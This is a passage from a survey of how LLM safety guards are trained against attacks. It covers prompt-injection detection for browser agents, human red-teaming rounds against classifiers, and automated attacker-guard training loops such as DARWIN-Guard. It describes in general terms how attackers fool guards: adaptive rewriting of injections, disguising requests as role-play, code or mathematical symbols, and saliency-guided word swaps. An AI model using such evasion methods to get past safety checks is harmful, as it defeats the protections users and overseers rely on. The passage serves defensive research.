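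The same approach works for prompt injections. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected pages that a deployed browser agent had read over about a year. A classifier and 25 text patterns flagged 1.09 million distinct pages as possible attacks. Three language models then voted twice each on every flagged page and confirmed an injection on 5.3% of them. The researchers trained a small detector on the confirmed injections and examples from an older dataset. It scored an F1 of 98.3 on HTML pages and wrongly flagged 1.35% of harmless ones. GPT-6 Astra, the best general-purpose model in the comparison, scored 91.6 and wrongly flagged 14.3%.

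### Attacks that the filter hides

Most of the detector's test pages had been selected the same way as its training pages. If the original classifier and the text patterns both missed a kind of injection, that kind is absent from both sets, and the high score doesn't measure how well the detector catches it.

WildTeaming has the same problem at more than one stage. A conversation entered its pool only if the Moderation API flagged it and its prompt then got Tulu2-7B to give an answer that Llama Guard classified as harmful. The pool therefore excluded any jailbreak that the API or Llama Guard missed. An earlier version of OpenAI's API used a filter that Markov and colleagues had trained on data that was only about 5% non-English. If later versions kept that bias, the tactics WildTeaming mined also favour English.

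Adding a second classifier reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Lattice* (2026) describes a system that looks for conversations that a general safety classifier flags but its own guard lets through. In one test it found eight such conversations, and updates based on them raised the guard's F1 from 86% to 93%. Ming and colleagues object that an attack missed by both classifiers goes undetected. They raise a similar objection to *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a guard that updates itself on prompts it classifies as unusual. In their tests, it did not classify misinformation written in ordinary prose as unusual, so it never adapted, and it scored an F1 of 18.8% on false claims about territorial sovereignty.

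Random sampling is the simplest remedy, because no classifier decides which texts people review. But at the rate OpenAI measured, reviewers would have to read more than 3,000 texts to find one example of threatening hate. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a check that needs less human review, for a guard whose developers mostly revise its written rules instead of retraining it. A stronger model judges real conversations without access to the guard's verdicts, and people review the cases where the two disagree. They also review a sample of the cases where the two agree, which can expose mistakes that both models make.

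User reports don't rely on the classifier. Sangfor learns of most new categories of harm from its customers, such as a bank that noticed the guard letting through requests for help with gambling. But *LiSA* (2026) points out that reports are sparse and that frequent retraining is often impractical. Users whose jailbreaks worked also have little reason to report them.

Another option is to test what a suspicious prompt does. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) built a monitor that replaces the harmful request in a prompt with ten others and counts how many kinds of harmful answer a chatbot gives. They tested it on prompts from two automated attacks, GCG and AutoDAN, that were missing from their training data and were not designed to evade detection. The monitor caught 59% of the GCG prompts and 40% of the AutoDAN prompts, while their trained detector caught 12% and 9%.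 However, the monitor examines a prompt only if the Moderation API has flagged the chatbot's original reply, so it also misses jailbreaks whose replies the API doesn't flag.

### How quickly collected attacks go out of date

Piet and colleagues also measured how quickly a detector becomes outdated. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023, and trained a detector on the first month. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

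Retraining every week solved this, even without new human labels. The detector labelled each week's prompts itself and then trained on those labels. Over the whole period, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.1%, as many as a detector retrained on correct labels. A detector that was never retrained caught 95.8%.

These were favourable conditions. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks were made by inserting different harmful requests into just 76 published templates, so the attacks changed slowly. The researchers also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or did not try to evade it. The results also depended on which prompts were used for retraining. When the detector retrained only on the half of the prompts where its predictions were least confident, it did slightly worse than if it had never retrained. OpenAI could make good use of uncertain examples because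 people labelled them, but a detector that labels its own uncertain examples risks learning its own mistakes.

A new kind of attack is harder to keep up with. Sangfor updated its guard five times before training it on requests disguised in mathematical symbols. Those five updates raised its F1 on such requests only from 58 to 69, and the sixth, which targeted them, raised it to 97. Watching forums and research papers can help a company make such an update sooner, but someone still has to notice the new technique first.

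Attackers can also do more than their old attacks suggest. Chen and colleagues replayed collected injections against seven AI agents and succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. They then used a program that revised the injection based on each agent's behaviour, with up to 64 attempts per task. Success rose to between 31% and 95%, counting only cases where a checking program confirmed that the attacker's goal had been met. The study targeted agents rather than guards, but a guard trained only on the original injections would have seen none of the revised ones.

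### Wrong labels and private data

Community jailbreak labels may not suit a guard. Piet and colleagues found 866 reusable jailbreak templates among 2,674 distinct prompts from JailbreakHub, and 72 more with a harmful request already attached. Many of the other prompts were role-play scenarios meant to produce explicit content. When Shen and colleagues checked their own labels on a sample of 400 prompts, their three labellers agreed almost perfectly. The two groups therefore probably defined jailbreaks differently, since Piet and colleagues wanted only those that work with any request.

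To catch ordinary labelling mistakes, Markov and colleagues split the training data in two, trained a model on each half, and used each model to check the labels in the other half. People then reviewed a sample of the disputed labels. If more than 30% of the sample was wrong, they relabelled all the disputed examples.

Attackers could also corrupt the data by sending misleading prompts to a service that learns from its traffic. Sangfor has a person confirm each new threat, partly for this reason. *Persona Guardrail* limits how many examples can come from any one source.

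Privacy restricts all this work. Piet and colleagues used public data because privacy rules made it impractical to test on chatbot providers' own traffic. Pfister and colleagues deleted prompts in which a program had detected personal information. Chen and colleagues kept each injection word for word but replaced names, addresses and other identifying details on the page around it, and people checked about a tenth of the results. OpenAI did not release its test set of real traffic, so outsiders could not check its results on that data. Sangfor published test sets for six of its threats, drawn largely from live traffic, so other developers can test their own guards on them.

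## What did the first attack-and-retrain rounds with human testers find?

A developer can pay people to attack a guard before real users do, retrain it on the attacks that worked, and then pay them to try again. Early experiments with this method, from 2019 to 2022, used small classifiers much weaker than today's guards. They are still useful because the researchers recorded both how many old attacks the retrained classifier caught and how hard it was to fool with new ones.

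### Three rounds against an offensive-language filter

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, roughly a tenth of them offensive. They then asked crowdworkers to write messages that the classifier would pass but that the workers considered unacceptable in a friendly chat with a stranger. The workers saw only the verdict on each message. They could earn up to five points at a time, with two tries at each point.

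After collecting 1,000 messages that fooled the classifier, the researchers retrained it on them, adding nine harmless chat messages for every attack. The workers then attacked the new version. The researchers collected three batches this way. From the second round on, a message counted only if it fooled both the original classifier and the latest one.

The workers' average score fell from 4.56 points in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. The original classifier still passed 83% of the messages they tried in the third round, while the latest version passed 19%, so the workers had not simply become tired or careless. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) describes a similar pattern over 20 rounds on a different task, judging whether one statement follows from another. People's success rate stayed roughly constant against a fixed model and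 fell against one that the researchers kept updating.

Dinan and colleagues also kept back 100 attacks from each round for testing. The table shows unsafe recall, here the share of offensive messages that each version flagged:

| Classifier | Wikipedia comments | Round 1 attacks | Round 2 attacks | Round 3 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Version 1 (retrained after round 1) | 84% | 70% | 0% | 22% |
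| Version 2 (after round 2) | 85% | 81% | 57% | 0% |
| Version 3 (after round 3) | 86% | 86% | 59% | 50% |
| Trained on ordinary offensive messages instead | 82% | 58% | 20% | 8% |

The zeros are by design, since the researchers kept only messages that had fooled both the original classifier and the latest version. Version 3 caught most of the first-round attacks but only half of the third-round ones, although it had trained on equal numbers of each.

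For the comparison in the last row, workers wrote 3,000 offensive messages without trying to fool a classifier. Training on these messages helped against first-round attacks but hardly at all against third-round attacks, because the attackers had changed how they wrote. About 18% of the comparison messages contained a common obscenity, compared with 1% to 3% of the attacks. Workers fooled the classifier with negation, figures of speech, and remarks that are offensive only to readers with the relevant background knowledge.

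Retraining reduced the classifier's precision on ordinary Wikipedia comments from 85% for the original version to 71% for version 3, which works out to about two and a half times as many false alarms.

The researchers then showed workers part of a conversation and asked for a reply that was offensive in context, such as telling someone who loves to read that menus don't count. Against version 3, which they had trained on single messages, the average score rose again, to 2.89. The true rise may have been larger. The paper also reports that 77% of these messages got through, which should have produced a score above four, since workers had two tries per point. To recover, the researchers had to give the classifier the conversation as well as train it on the new attacks. After that training, its F1 was 66.4 with the conversation and 59.0 without it.

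### Catching old attacks and resisting new ones

Testing a retrained classifier on attacks that fooled the previous version overstates its improvement. The previous version scores zero on those attacks because they were chosen for fooling it, so almost any other classifier will do better. For example, version 1 caught 22% of the third-round attacks while version 2 caught none, because the workers had selected messages that version 2 missed. Version 1 had trained on fewer attacks and was not the stronger classifier.

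The collected attacks also reflect the habits of the people who wrote them. Suppose (with invented numbers) that ten tricks work against a guard, and 95 of 100 collected attacks use the same two. If retraining teaches the guard to catch those two, its error on the collected attacks falls from 100% to 5%. But the other eight tricks still work, and an attacker who notices that the first two now fail may need only a few more minutes to find one.

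*Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020), a larger project on hate speech, shows how far apart the two measures can be. The researchers hired 20 trained annotators, who produced about 41,000 entries over four rounds. The first retraining doubled the classifier's F1 on first-round attacks from 45 to 90, but the share of new entries that fooled it fell only from 55% to 34%. That share fell to 28% in the third round and stayed there in the fourth, although the researchers had added almost 10,000 more entries to the data.

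These percentages probably understate the improvement, because the annotators were getting better too. The researchers gave them a list of known weaknesses in the second round and later sent them to hateful websites for inspiration. The success rate of new attacks therefore depends on the attackers' skill as well as on the classifier. A score on old attacks also depends on who wrote them, since performance dropped substantially when Vidgen and colleagues tested a classifier on entries by annotators whose work it had not trained on.

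### A filter for injuries in stories

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, measured how many minutes it took to find a new attack. They worked at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, and were interested in systems for which a single failure could be catastrophic. As a harmless stand-in, they used a language model that continues fan fiction and tried to stop it from ever writing that a character was injured.

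The model read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth. A separate classifier with 304 million parameters acted as the guard, scoring each proposal from 0 to 1 for injury and rejecting it if the score was too high. Injury meant anything at least as bad as a cut or bruise, including illness and death, and it had to be new or worse than the earlier sentences suggested.

The researchers set the threshold at about 0.002, so the classifier blocked any sentence it rated more than about 0.2% likely to contain an injury. It rejected roughly a quarter of harmless sentences. These false alarms did little harm because the story model could propose up to 100 alternatives. Readers who compared the filtered stories with unfiltered ones liked them almost equally. A guard that checks users' prompts can't make up for its false alarms this way, because it can't replace a blocked question with another.

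The first classifier trained on about 166,000 labelled examples. Redwood then attacked it in three ways and retrained it after each:

- Contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand while watching the classifier's score.
- GPT-3 paraphrased successful attacks, and people labelled the results, which added 12,514 examples.
- Contractors rewrote existing injurious passages with the help of software, which added 4,904.

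The software used the classifier's weights to highlight the words that most affected the score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the software listed plausible replacements, starting with the one that would lower the score most. The contractor had to pick changes that kept the injury in the story. The contractors therefore had more access than an ordinary chatbot user, and they could make as many attempts as they liked.

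### Minutes per new failure

To compare the classifiers, Ziegler and colleagues added up the time that contractors spent attacking each one and divided it by the number of attacks that worked. An attack worked if the score fell below the strict threshold and other contractors agreed that the passage contained an injury. In the main experiment, which used the software, the researchers assigned contractors to a different classifier each day over 14 days without telling them which one it was. A smaller experiment compared attacks with and without the software. The results, with 95% confidence intervals for the times, were:

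| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per new failure, with software | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |
| Minutes per new failure, without software | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |
| Injuries missed among 2,447 in ordinary text | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless sentences blocked in ordinary text | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Contractors could still beat the final classifier with new attacks, but finding one took 26 minutes instead of 13. The classifier also caught most of the attacks that contractors had aimed at its predecessors, so a test using only those old attacks would have made it look almost completely fixed.

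The researchers estimated that, on ordinary text, the filtered story model let an injury through about 0.003% of the time before adversarial training and 0.002% after, a difference well within the margin of error. In its original report, Redwood Research estimated that finding one failure of the first classifier by random sampling would cost about $10,000, because people would have to label some 30,000 passages. A contractor with the software could find one for about $8. At the same rate, finding a failure of the final classifier would cost about $16. A very low failure rate on ordinary inputs is therefore a poor guide to how long a determined attacker will need to find a failure.

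One commenter on that report argued that a doubling was too small to count as substantial, and said they had hoped for an improvement of several orders of magnitude. Ziegler replied that the project had made more progress on attack than on defence. He guessed that a person without the software would still need at least several hours to find a clear-cut failure, but the team had not tested this on the final classifier.

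One weakness of time per failure as a measure is that it depends on what counts as a failure. Most of the contractors' successes were borderline, such as a remark implying that someone had been hurt the day before. Their instructions encouraged this by rewarding a low score, however mild the injury. The labellers also had no "unsure" option in this test, so they marked many doubtful passages as injuries. One researcher, using the same software, took about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a character plainly and violently dies. The final classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury. The 26-minute average comes mostly from mild cases, so it doesn't show how long the worst failures take to find.

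### Redwood's later verdict

In September 2022, four months after the paper, Redwood Research wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that its classifier was not robust and that its first announcement had been too positive. Ziegler told Filan (2022), in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, that the results were "a little bit disappointing". Buck Shlegeris, a coauthor, still held that view years later. He told Greenblatt in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* that the techniques had made the classifier somewhat more robust, "but not hugely", and that the paper had little influence on the guards Anthropic later built.

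In the September post, Redwood Research also suspected that the gains came mostly from the classifier learning to recognise signs of the contractors' attacks and raise its score for any passage that had them, without getting better at spotting injuries elsewhere. A follow-up check fits this explanation. With the threshold at 0.5 instead of 0.002, the classifier passed more than 99% of the software-assisted attacks in a validation set, most of which did contain injuries. It had learned to score them slightly higher, which was enough to block them only at the very strict threshold. The time needed to make an attack without the software doubled as well, so the classifier had not just learned the marks of the software. But it had also trained on handwritten attacks, so this result doesn't rule out the explanation.

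The team blamed several of its own choices rather than adversarial training itself. These included a small model, a broad definition of injury and too few updates. Contractors had found a few simple tactics and kept reusing them, and the team retrained the classifier only once while collecting the software-assisted attacks. The team thought that retraining after each of many small batches would have blocked those tactics sooner and pushed the contractors to look for others.

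Human testers write attacks slowly, at high cost and in small batches. Ziegler and colleagues had tried to train a language model to write the attacks instead, but it kept producing similar passages, many of them harmless ones that a classifier wrongly flagged. They also doubted that the idea could work in principle, because if an attacking model could reliably tell which passages were injurious, a classifier built from the same model should be able to learn to do the same. When Filan questioned this argument, Ziegler agreed that they had overstated it, since an automated attacker could still find the passages that would be most useful for people to label.

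## What happens when an automated attacker and a guard train against each other?

Ziegler and colleagues doubted that a language model could replace their contractors, because a model that could tell which passages were harmful could itself serve as the classifier. Later systems avoid this problem by disguising prompts whose labels are already known. Because nobody has to write or label the attacks by hand, a developer can run many more rounds of in-loop adversarial training, with new attacks on each version of the guard, than Redwood Research did.

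Guards trained this way score higher on standard benchmarks than guards trained on a fixed set of attacks. There is much less evidence that they can resist attackers other than the program they trained against.

### DARWIN-Guard's training loop

The best-documented example is DARWIN-Guard, which Qi and colleagues introduced in July 2026. They started from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, which flagged 98.2% of the 400 plainly stated harmful instructions in HarmBench, a standard test set. But an automated attacker that could make up to 60 attempts at each instruction, with the guard's verdict after each one, got a harmful version of 99.7% of the instructions labelled safe, needing 2.5 attempts on average.

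The attacker is an automated rewriter that learns from feedback. Each round of training against it has four steps:

1. The system draws harmful prompts from the vanilla part of WildJailbreak, and harmless ones from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that language models tend to refuse.
2. The attacker rewrites each prompt until the current guard misclassifies it or 20 tries are spent. For a harmful prompt it is looking for a verdict of "safe", and for a harmless one "unsafe".
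3. A larger language model, Gemma 4 31B, compares each rewrite with its original and discards it if the task or the correct label has changed.
4. The guard trains once on the remaining rewrites and their originals, all with the original labels.

The next round starts from the updated guard. In the notation used earlier, where x is the original prompt, x′ the rewrite and y the correct label, training minimises

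$$\rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta, x', y)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta, x, y)\right]$$

The loss L is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the guard gives the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and 2.3 when it is 0.1. The first term therefore mostly corrects the guard's mistakes on disguised prompts. The second term stops the guard from getting worse on ordinary prompts, and λ sets how much those prompts count.

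This only approximates the worst-case formula. The attacker stops at the first rewrite that fools the guard, which may not be the one with the highest loss. If all 20 tries fail, x′ is the last rewrite tried.

### Why the filter matters

Wrong labels are a bigger danger in a loop than in a fixed dataset, because the attacker selects for them. Suppose (with invented numbers) that out of every 100 rewrites of harmful requests, six stay harmful and fool the guard, while two lose their harmful intent and the guard correctly passes them. A program that uses only the original labels counts all eight as successes. Only 2% of the rewrites are mislabeled, but they make up a quarter of the counted successes. If retraining then cuts the real successes from six to one, the mislabeled rewrites make up two thirds.

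Without a filter, the better the guard got, the more a loop like this would teach it that harmless text is harmful. Gemma has an easier task than the guard because it is given the original prompt and only has to decide whether the rewrite asks for the same thing. It is also almost four times the guard's size. This largely answers Ziegler's objection, although any mistakes Gemma makes still end up in the training data.

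### Ten thousand examples

DARWIN-Guard needed surprisingly little data. Each round uses 25 harmful and 225 harmless prompts, each in its original and disguised form, for a total of 500 examples. Twenty rounds make 10,000 examples, of which 1,000 are harmful, and only 500 of those are disguised. WildGuard's training set had more than 15,000 disguised harmful prompts, but WildGuard started from a general language model, while DARWIN-Guard started from a guard that had already trained on more than a million examples.

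Unsafe recall rose even though 90% of the examples in the mix were harmless. A drop might have been expected, because the Qwen team had found that adding safe examples made a guard more willing to pass borderline text.

Most of the computation goes into finding the examples. At up to 20 tries each, 5,000 source prompts could take 100,000 rewrites, each with a call to the guard. Rewrites that the filter rejects add to that total.

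### What the loop adds to a fixed set of attacks

To find out whether the loop itself helps, Qi and colleagues trained several versions of the guard and compared their average unsafe recall on nine benchmarks:

| Training | Average unsafe recall | Average share missed |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3Guard as released) | 84.7% | 15.3% |
| Fixed set of attacks | 89.6% | 10.4% |
| Fixed attackers (two versions) | 90.3% and 92.5% | 9.7% and 7.5% |
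| Loop without feedback from the guard | 91.7% | 8.3% |
| Full loop | 95.0% | 5.0% |

The fixed set of attacks accounted for 4.9 of the 10.3 points of improvement. The full loop then halved the remaining misses. Feedback from the guard added 3.3 points, which supports the view that attacks aimed at the current guard improve it more than attacks that are merely varied. But the better of the two fixed attackers came within 2.5 points of the full loop. The published settings list a single random seed, so chance differences between training runs could explain part of a gap that small.

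The size of the overall gain also depends on the choice of benchmarks. In the first version of the paper, which used twelve, DARWIN-Guard scored 91.6% and Qwen3Guard 85.9%. The current version drops four of those, including the two on which DARWIN-Guard had scored lowest (75.6% and 82.8%), and adds one, S-Eval. On the eight benchmarks that both versions use, the first version's scores average 93.7% for DARWIN-Guard and 88.8% for Qwen3Guard, a gain of 4.9 points. The larger gain in the current version must come from S-Eval or from changes the researchers made to the guard and the tests.

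All of these figures measure only recall. DARWIN-Guard let through nearly every prompt in sets of ordinary exam-style questions, but those are an easy test for false alarms.

### Old guards against new attackers

Researchers can learn little about progress by testing only the newest attacker against the newest guard. If the attacker wins as often in the last round as in the first, both sides may have improved or neither may have. Researchers therefore save copies of both models during training and test attackers and guards from different rounds against each other.

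Qi and colleagues saved the attacker and the guard at seven stages, as the attacker's collection of rewriting strategies grew from 50 to 200. They ran every saved attacker against every saved guard on HarmBench. The attacker had 60 queries per request and received only the guard's response to each query. An attack succeeded if the guard labelled the prompt safe and GPT-4o judged that the prompt kept its harmful intent.

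The attacker with 150 strategies beat the guard from the 50-strategy stage on 84% of requests. That guard had already trained against an automated attacker, so a few rounds of adversarial training gave little protection against a later version of the same attacker. Earlier attackers had low success rates against later guards.

The researchers also kept some attack families out of the whole process. They grouped attacks by how they work rather than by wording, and removed near-duplicates with a similarity filter and manual review. They then combined 30 held-out strategies with 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. The attack success rate on these prompts fell from 54% against the first saved guard to 26% against the last.

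This is the best evidence that what DARWIN-Guard learned generalizes beyond the attacker it trained against. The remaining 26% ASR is still high, because it means the guard missed about a quarter of individual prompts. The prompts were generated once and never adapted to the guard, so an attacker who can retry should do better.

### Where the test prompts come from

DARWIN-Guard's harmful training prompts come from WildJailbreak, which uses the same method of making prompts as WildGuardTest, one of the nine benchmarks. The attacker starts from different disguises, but the underlying requests probably resemble those in the test. In the first version of the paper, recall on WildGuardTest rose from 84.8% to 90.2%.

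The attacker's training material may also overlap with public jailbreaks. Some of its strategies come from community discussions and technical documents, and another benchmark, JailbreakHub, consists of jailbreaks that people posted online. If the two overlapped heavily, the guard should have improved a lot on JailbreakHub. In the first version, it improved by only 2.8 points, from 80.4% to 83.2%, less than on the other jailbreak benchmarks. Copying is therefore unlikely to explain the overall gain. The small improvement also means that training against an automated attacker helped only a little with jailbreaks written by people.

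Three more of the nine benchmarks, HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, left almost no room for improvement because Qwen3Guard already caught about 98% of their prompts. The researchers excluded HarmBench and AdvBench when building the attacker's strategies, so at least the requests in those two benchmarks did not shape the attacker.

### Attacking a chatbot and training the guard once

Developers can also use an automated attacker to train a guard without running the two in a loop. *Graph of Attacks with Pruning* (Schwartz, Bespalov and colleagues, 2025) describes GAP, a program that rewrites harmful requests until a chatbot answers them and reuses what worked on earlier requests. The researchers, most of them at Amazon, used GAP to disguise 1,079 harmful prompts, added 1,087 undisguised harmless ones, and fine-tuned Meta's Prompt Guard on part of the combined set.

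They then tested the guard on attacks that four programs had made from AdvBench requests. For comparison, they also trained a version on attacks from TAP, an older program that GAP builds on. The table gives the share of attacks that each version flagged:

| Attack program | Original Prompt Guard | Trained on TAP attacks | Trained on GAP attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 16% | 52% | 70% |
| TAP | 22% | 60% | 66% |
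| GCG | 99% | 94% | 100% |
| GPTFuzzer | 100% | 88% | 100% |

One round of training on GAP's attacks helped the guard a great deal and also helped against TAP. But both programs had aimed their attacks at chatbots and received no feedback from the guard. Schwartz and colleagues report no test in which GAP attacked the retrained guard, so the 70% measures how well the guard recognises the kind of prompt it trained on.

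The retrained guard's false alarm rate varied widely across datasets. It flagged 4.7% of the harmless prompts from its own dataset and 6.1% of those in ToxicChat, but 56.1% of those in OpenAI's moderation test set, up from 43.6% before training. It flagged 59.4% of the harmful prompts in that last set, so it barely distinguished them from the harmless ones.

The paper's headline claim, a 183.6% increase in average accuracy, depends on a strange baseline. On ToxicChat, the original Prompt Guard flagged 14% of the harmful prompts and 95% of the harmless ones. Reversing its verdicts would have caught 86% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones, almost as good as the retrained guard. The original guard may have been badly suited to this test, or the researchers may have misread its labels.

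### A loop with a proof

The theory of games offers something that most of these experiments lack, a guarantee that the training settles down. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, prove one for DuoGuard, a small guard that trains against a text generator. The game is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p_\phi}\left[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x')\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\phi \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

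Here p_φ is the generator's probability distribution over texts, and p_θ is the guard's over labels. The first term is the guard's loss on the generated texts; the guard is trained to lower it and the generator to raise it. The second term is a penalty, scaled by β, that grows as the generator moves away from its starting model, p_ref.

According to the theorem, this game has a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, and for a suitable β, alternating updates shrink the distance to it by at least a constant factor each time. The proof relies on the game being convex for one player and concave for the other when each can choose any probability distribution. Real neural networks can't represent every distribution, and the game isn't convex-concave in their weights, so the theorem describes an idealised version of the training.

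The penalty also limits what the guarantee is worth. The generator's best response has a simple form:

$$p_\phi(x') \;\propto\; p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x')\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\text{guard's loss on } x'}{\beta}\right)$$

Training makes the generator more likely to write texts that fool the guard, but it does so by multiplying each text's starting probability. With β at 1, if the guard's loss on a text is 3, the text's probability relative to a text with zero loss rises about 20-fold. If the starting model would write that text once in a billion attempts, the trained generator will still almost never write it. The equilibrium therefore protects against attackers who write much as the starting model does. Deng and colleagues overstate this result when they conclude that the guard does its best to detect all possible harmful inputs.

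The generator is a language model with 8 billion parameters, and the guard has half a billion. The generator writes eight versions of each example, in English, French, German or Spanish. It gets separate instructions for safe and unsafe texts, so each version should keep the original's label. Texts that the guard misclassifies join the training set. The generator then trains to prefer texts that the guard misclassified over those it classified correctly, and the guard trains again from scratch on everything collected so far.

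DuoGuard averaged an F1 of 74.9 on six English benchmarks, compared with 63.4 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, although the larger guard did better on two of them. The loop helped most in languages other than English. English made up 81% of the original training data but only 13% of the texts the first round added, because the guard was making more of its mistakes in other languages. The loop was therefore good at finding gaps in the training data. The six benchmarks are fixed collections of prompts and responses, so they don't test whether the loop also made the guard harder to attack.

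### Forgetting and cycling

A guard that trains only on the latest attacks can lose its ability to catch older ones, a problem known as forgetting. The GAP experiment has a small example, in which Prompt Guard caught all of GPTFuzzer's prompts before training on TAP's attacks and 88% afterward.

Developers have several ways to limit forgetting. Deng and colleagues keep every example and retrain from scratch. Qi and colleagues continue training the previous guard, but their attacker adds new strategies without dropping the old ones, so old kinds of attack can still appear in training. Sangfor, which updates its guard from live traffic, checks each new version against earlier threats before release.

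*EvoDefense* (2026) describes a riskier schedule, in which the guard retrains whenever the system has collected 20 new examples, going over them ten times. Redwood Research had recommended frequent small updates because they stop an attacker from reusing one trick for long. But training repeatedly on so few examples can easily make a model lose what it learned earlier. *EvoDefense* updates the guard with LoRA, which may reduce this loss because it trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights unchanged.

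Cycling is repeated forgetting. Suppose learning to catch role-play makes a guard worse at catching requests in code. The attacker switches to code, the guard learns to catch that but gets worse at catching role-play, and the attacker switches back. Each side keeps beating its latest opponent, so every round looks like progress, but the guard in round 20 is no better overall than the guard in round 2.

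Testing old copies of the attacker and guard against new ones can expose this. *FORK* (2026) describes updating an attacker and a guard four times each. The attacker had five attempts per task and could learn from each refusal. The attackers' average success rate was 51.0% against the original guard, 36.5% after the guard's first update and 32.7% after its second. The guard made most of its progress in those two updates.

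After that, the pattern was less regular. The third version of the guard had just trained against the third attacker, but the second attacker was the strongest against it. Even the fourth attacker, which had trained against that guard, did worse than the second. This is consistent with cycling, but the evidence is weak. The test used only 65 pairs of tasks, so a difference of one or two points is about one task, and all the pairs came from the training set.

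Updating a guard on real failures can go wrong in a related way. Ming and colleagues found that Sangfor's guard tends either to block too much or to miss too much when a threat is unfamiliar. A batch with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples can therefore contain far more mistakes of one kind than the other. Their system runs the deployed guard on each new batch and adjusts the mix to focus on the guard's errors. When they reversed the adjustment, the retrained guard did worse.

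### Overfitting to one attacker

Even a guard that forgets nothing and never cycles may have learned only to beat the one attacker it trained against. The clearest warning comes from *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (2025), which trained an attacking model against the chatbot itself instead of a separate guard. The attacker first succeeded 73% of the time against an already hardened chatbot, but only 7% of the time by the end of training.

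Qi and colleagues later ran their own attacker on the released defender. It succeeded on 92% of harmful requests within 60 queries, taking about 21 queries on average. Against three chatbots from another co-training project, MAGIC, the success rates were 97% to 100%. The 7% and the 92% come from different tests with different rules, so the gap between them doesn't precisely measure overfitting. But the 7% clearly reflected the defender's resistance to the attacker it trained with, and it resisted a new attacker far less well.

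One possible remedy is to train against several attackers at once. *Peer Pressure* (2026) describes a method that develops populations of attackers and defenders, mainly for computer code but also for jailbreaks. An attacker learns nothing if it never wins, so the researchers first trained theirs on about 4,000 pairs of plain and disguised requests from WildJailbreak. After that, 41% of its attempts met their conditions for success. They scored the guard on WildGuardTest, which is related to WildJailbreak, so using a population of attackers doesn't remove the problem of related training and test sources.

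Another remedy is to test the guard on attacks that weren't used to train it. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) includes one attack method whose techniques were not used in training. Its 3-billion-parameter defence model, when used as a guard, caught nearly 100% of the attacks in the paper's tests, about 14 percentage points more than Qwen3Guard. Those attacks are realistic because they had already succeeded against a chatbot, but the tests don't show how well the guard would detect attacks designed to evade it.

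DARWIN-Guard is now roughly where the *Lifelong Safety Alignment* defender was when the 7% was its only result. Its developers have tested it against their own attacker and on fixed sets of prompts, but no outside group appears to have published an attack on it. Outsiders could start now because the weights are public, and access to the weights would give them an advantage that the attacker in DARWIN-Guard's training never had. However, the public weights may belong to an earlier version of the guard, because the model card, ZJU-Safety's *DARWIN Guard*, still lists the scores from the first version of the paper.

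## Does a guard that reasons before its verdict resist attacks better?

Most guards learn to resist disguises by training on examples of them, as DARWIN-Guard did over twenty rounds. Developers of a reasoning guard also train it to write an analysis before its verdict. They hypothesize that spelling out what a disguised request asks for will make the guard depend less on the request's surface wording. Suppose a prompt tells a long story about a locksmith and ends by asking for the locksmith's exact instructions to an apprentice. An ordinary guard may react mainly to the story, while a guard that first writes "the user wants instructions for opening this lock" can base its verdict on that sentence.

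Lin and colleagues split the judgement into two steps. The guard first writes an analysis, r, of the prompt x, then gives a verdict, y, that depends on both x and r. If a disguise leads the guard to write that a harmful request is harmless, the verdict will probably be wrong too.

So far, there is only weak evidence that reasoning before the verdict helps a guard resist attacks. With the training data held fixed, reasoning adds about one F1 point on standard benchmarks and nothing on the prompts in WildGuardTest. In one small experiment, reasoning brought a larger gain on disguised prompts but also more false alarms.

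### How GuardReasoner learns to reason

In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained guards with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to reason about prompts and responses. They started from four labelled datasets, and about two thirds of the items came from WildGuard's training set. For each item, they gave GPT-4o the prompt, the chatbot's response and the correct labels, and had it write short reasoning steps leading to those labels. This produced about 127,000 samples with 460,000 steps, an average of between three and four steps per sample.

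GPT-4o was given the labels, so its explanations justify those labels rather than show how it would have classified the text without them. Where a label was wrong, it had to argue for the wrong label. That probably happened fairly often, since human annotators disagreed with about one in twelve of WildGuard's prompt labels.

Training has two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the guard learns to reproduce both the explanation and the labels. The loss is the negative log-probability that the guard assigns to the two together, $-\log p_\theta(r, y \mid x)$. The explanation is many times longer than the labels, so most of this training teaches the guard to write analyses like GPT-4o's.

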